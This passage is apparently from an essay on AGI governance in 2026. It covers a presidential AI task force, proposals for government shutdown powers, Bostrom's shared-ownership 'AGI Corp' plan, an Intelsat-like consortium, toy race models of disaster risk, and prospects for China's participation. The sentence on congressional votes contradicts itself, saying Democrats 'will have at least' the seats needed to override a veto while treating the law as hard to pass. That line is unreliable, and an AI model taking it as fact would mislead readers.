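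On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The group also includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), it is not a research laboratory, so it is not a Manhattan Project for AI.

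KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton has called superintelligence a national security issue and rejected a pause because other countries are continuing to develop it. He wants companies to report incidents promptly and to repair the harm their systems do. But mandatory reporting was still under consideration in mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). For now, the task force's influence comes from its members' other jobs. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon can decide what to buy.

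Several proposals would give officials stronger powers.

- On 30 November Dario Amodei outlined a law under which the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.
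- A panel advising California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)).

The Democrats won large majorities in Congress in November 2026, but they will have at least 250 of the 290 House votes and 56 of the 67 Senate votes needed to override Trump's veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, therefore expects a strong standalone law to be difficult to pass and suggests adding AI rules to bills that have to pass. All these powers would let officials stop an AGI but not choose who uses it or collect its profits, so they fall well short of a government project.

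### One company that anyone can buy into

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, thinks investors should own the first AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes several versions of this plan. The most detailed version involves a single American company, "AGI Corp".

1. The company sells shares on the stock market to people, funds and governments all over the world, including those of rival powers. No country may hold more than a set limit, perhaps 20%.
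2. The American government helps the company get far ahead. It might provide subsidies and tax breaks, make it harder for competitors to buy advanced chips, and let the company take over its rivals without an antitrust case.
3. The government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.
4. The government keeps its power to regulate. It could forbid an unsafe product or halt development until the company met a safety standard.

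Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which would not get the special help in the second step. He takes no position on which version is better.

The right to profits would be spread much more widely than the votes. As an example, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the second and third, and founders or other key parties might receive the third. If these classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the shares, the third would have about 85% of the votes and the first less than 8%. If China bought the full 20% but only in ordinary shares, it would receive $1 trillion of a $5 trillion payout but have only 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely distributed, but his example would allow a company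 as founder-controlled as Meta.

He defends the fairness of share ownership by comparing it with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

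The comparison is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't show how the gains would be distributed. If the American government divided $5 trillion equally, each of about 340 million people would receive nearly $15,000. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares. If AGI Corp's ownership followed the same pattern worldwide, the richest 1% of humanity would receive about $33,000 each on average, and everyone else less than $300. Taxes and charities that held shares would spread the money further, but most people would still receive very little as shareholders.

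Shares also cost money. A share with an even chance of being worth $200 or nothing should cost about $100, so a buyer gains only $100 if the company succeeds, and the seller keeps $100 either way. The more confidently investors expect AGI, the more of the windfall goes to people who owned the company early. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, would pay people who had never invested.

Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, and that powerful investors are useful because they would defend the company against seizure. A new scheme designed for AGI would have no such defenders and no long legal tradition behind it. This protection is the plan's best feature, but it depends on the American government keeping its word when the company may be worth more than the rest of the economy. A later Congress could undo any promise. The president can already use the Defense Production Act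 to make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that the government can hurt a company without taking any shares, although investors evidently stayed confident.

### A national project, a company or a consortium

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed a third model, based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 with headquarters in Washington. Member countries invested in it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the network. The American member, Comsat, started with about 61%, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. Each country also had one vote in a separate assembly.

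| | National project | Open Global Investment | Consortium like Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | One government | Shareholders, according to their class of shares | Member states, mostly according to investment and use |
| Who receives the gains | The government, which decides whether to share them | Shareholders in many countries, and governments that tax them | Member states, according to investment |
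| What binds the project | The law of one country | Company law and the host's promises | A treaty |
| Who could overrule it | Courts and the legislature, if they know about it | The host government | The host government, by breaking the treaty |

Democratic control of a national project can be weak in practice. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned about it only after he became president, so voters could hardly have influenced it.

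A consortium gives foreign governments a direct say, while an ordinary shareholder in AGI Corp would have almost no direct say. But people whose governments did not join would have no claim, and citizens of a member state would receive money only if their government passed it on. Bostrom adds that private investors strengthen a project politically, because influential people would lose money if the host government seized it. He also doubts that an international research organisation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN could keep its work secret with staff from all over the world, or move as fast as a company. Intelsat avoided some of the secrecy problem because satellite operators did not have to hide their basic technology from one another.

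Under all three arrangements, if the data centres are in the United States, American officials would control the buildings and foreign governments would have only a legal claim through a treaty or share certificate. Bostrom therefore suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving other countries a joint off switch. If nine countries each held a cryptographic key and the computers ran only while at least four of them kept sending approval, it would take any six of them to stop the project. A host that wanted the AGI badly enough would presumably look for a way around the switch, so the switch might give other countries more time without guaranteeing their rights.

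### Whether a single project would end the race

Merging the American developers would remove the leader's closest rivals. The leader could then pause when its models became dangerous without losing customers to another American company. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project has the same purpose, but a government could merge the companies even if the runner-up refused.

The effect on safety depends largely on China's response. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the strongest Chinese developer has 0.8, and each has an enmity of 0.5. In the race model, whichever rival would find it most worthwhile to overtake the leader limits the leader's safety.

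| Situation | Lead over the rival that matters most | That rival's enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American developers compete | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| They merge, and their capability stays at 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| They merge and reach 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| They reach 1.1, and China starts a national project with a capability of 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

In the last row, China's response cancels the whole benefit of the merger. In 2024, Hadshar and colleagues gave this as one reason to doubt that there should be a single Western AGI project. An American project run for national security would look much more threatening to Beijing than several companies selling chatbots, and China might copy it. A merger could also make theft harder or easier, since one project has fewer buildings to guard but is a more valuable target.

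Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. While several companies have similar models, none of them can use its model unopposed, and customers can leave a company that treats them badly. Employees can leave too, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but the staff of the only AGI project would have no other AGI project to join. Fewer people would be able to refuse orders from whoever controlled that project, whether a president or a chief executive.

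Bostrom thinks his version reduces this danger, because the company and the government would each have a kind of veto over the other. That seems right while they disagree, but the vetoes would protect nobody else if the president and the company's managers wanted the same thing, and the company would have strong reasons to please a government that had suppressed all its competitors. However, a government that licensed only one project could make benefit sharing a condition of the licence, which would remove the fear that a rival would refuse to sign.

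The choice depends on whether an accident during a close race is a worse danger than the abuse of an AGI that works as intended. The race model includes only the risk of an accident. If a merger lowered that risk from 80% to 60%, someone who thought dictatorship unlikely would strongly favor it, but someone who thought the single project would almost certainly produce a dictatorship would oppose it.

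### What might bring China in

Bostrom admits that the chance to buy shares would not persuade China to give up its own AGI projects at present, though it might make them a little less urgent. The size of the effect depends on why China minds losing. Suppose the American leader is ahead by 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, so that the chance of disaster is 60%. If China minds losing only because of the money, a 20% stake in the winner lowers its enmity to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 50%. If China's enmity is instead 1, and half of that is fear of American military power, the same stake lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 78%.

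Shared ownership works better if it runs in both directions. In the first case, suppose the United States also received 20% of what a Chinese winner earned. China would then value its own safe success at 0.9 instead of 1, and an American one at 0.6 instead of 0.5. An American success would be worth a third less to China than its own, so China's enmity would be one third, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. Bostrom's model doesn't require the host to be American, but Beijing has moved the other way, as the Manus case showed. China also limits how much money its citizens can move abroad, so state funds would probably buy most of any Chinese stake in AGI Corp.

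China might be more willing to join a consortium than to depend on an American company, as Bostrom acknowledges. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because China joined it in 1977, although the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. Satellites are easier to share, however, because a telephone network becomes more useful to everyone as more countries connect to it, whereas an AGI may be most useful to a government when its rivals do not have one.

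In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Such a body could give poorer countries a voice and access to Chinese models, but it would not by itself give anyone a vote over an AGI developer. China's talks with the United States also fall short of shared ownership. Axios reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. These might help each side believe the other's warnings, which would be necessary before any agreement on ownership.

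*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a country could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. China needs money less than most countries do. Access to an American AGI would be worth more to it, but the American government could cut that off in a crisis, and Bostrom expects any host to be tempted to restrict sales for security reasons. Chips would be the most convincing offer, because China could keep using them if the agreement failed. But they would also shorten the American lead, so a government that wanted that lead as a margin for safety would have to give up some of it to make the offer believable.

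Data centres on Chinese soil raise the same problem. They would give Beijing something to seize if Washington broke its promises, but they would also put copies of the AGI within reach of Chinese intelligence. An American government would accept that risk only if it feared a race more than a Chinese copy of its best model. Clayton's remark to The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Financial Express, that "the risk of not being first is high" suggests that the current government does not fear a race that much.
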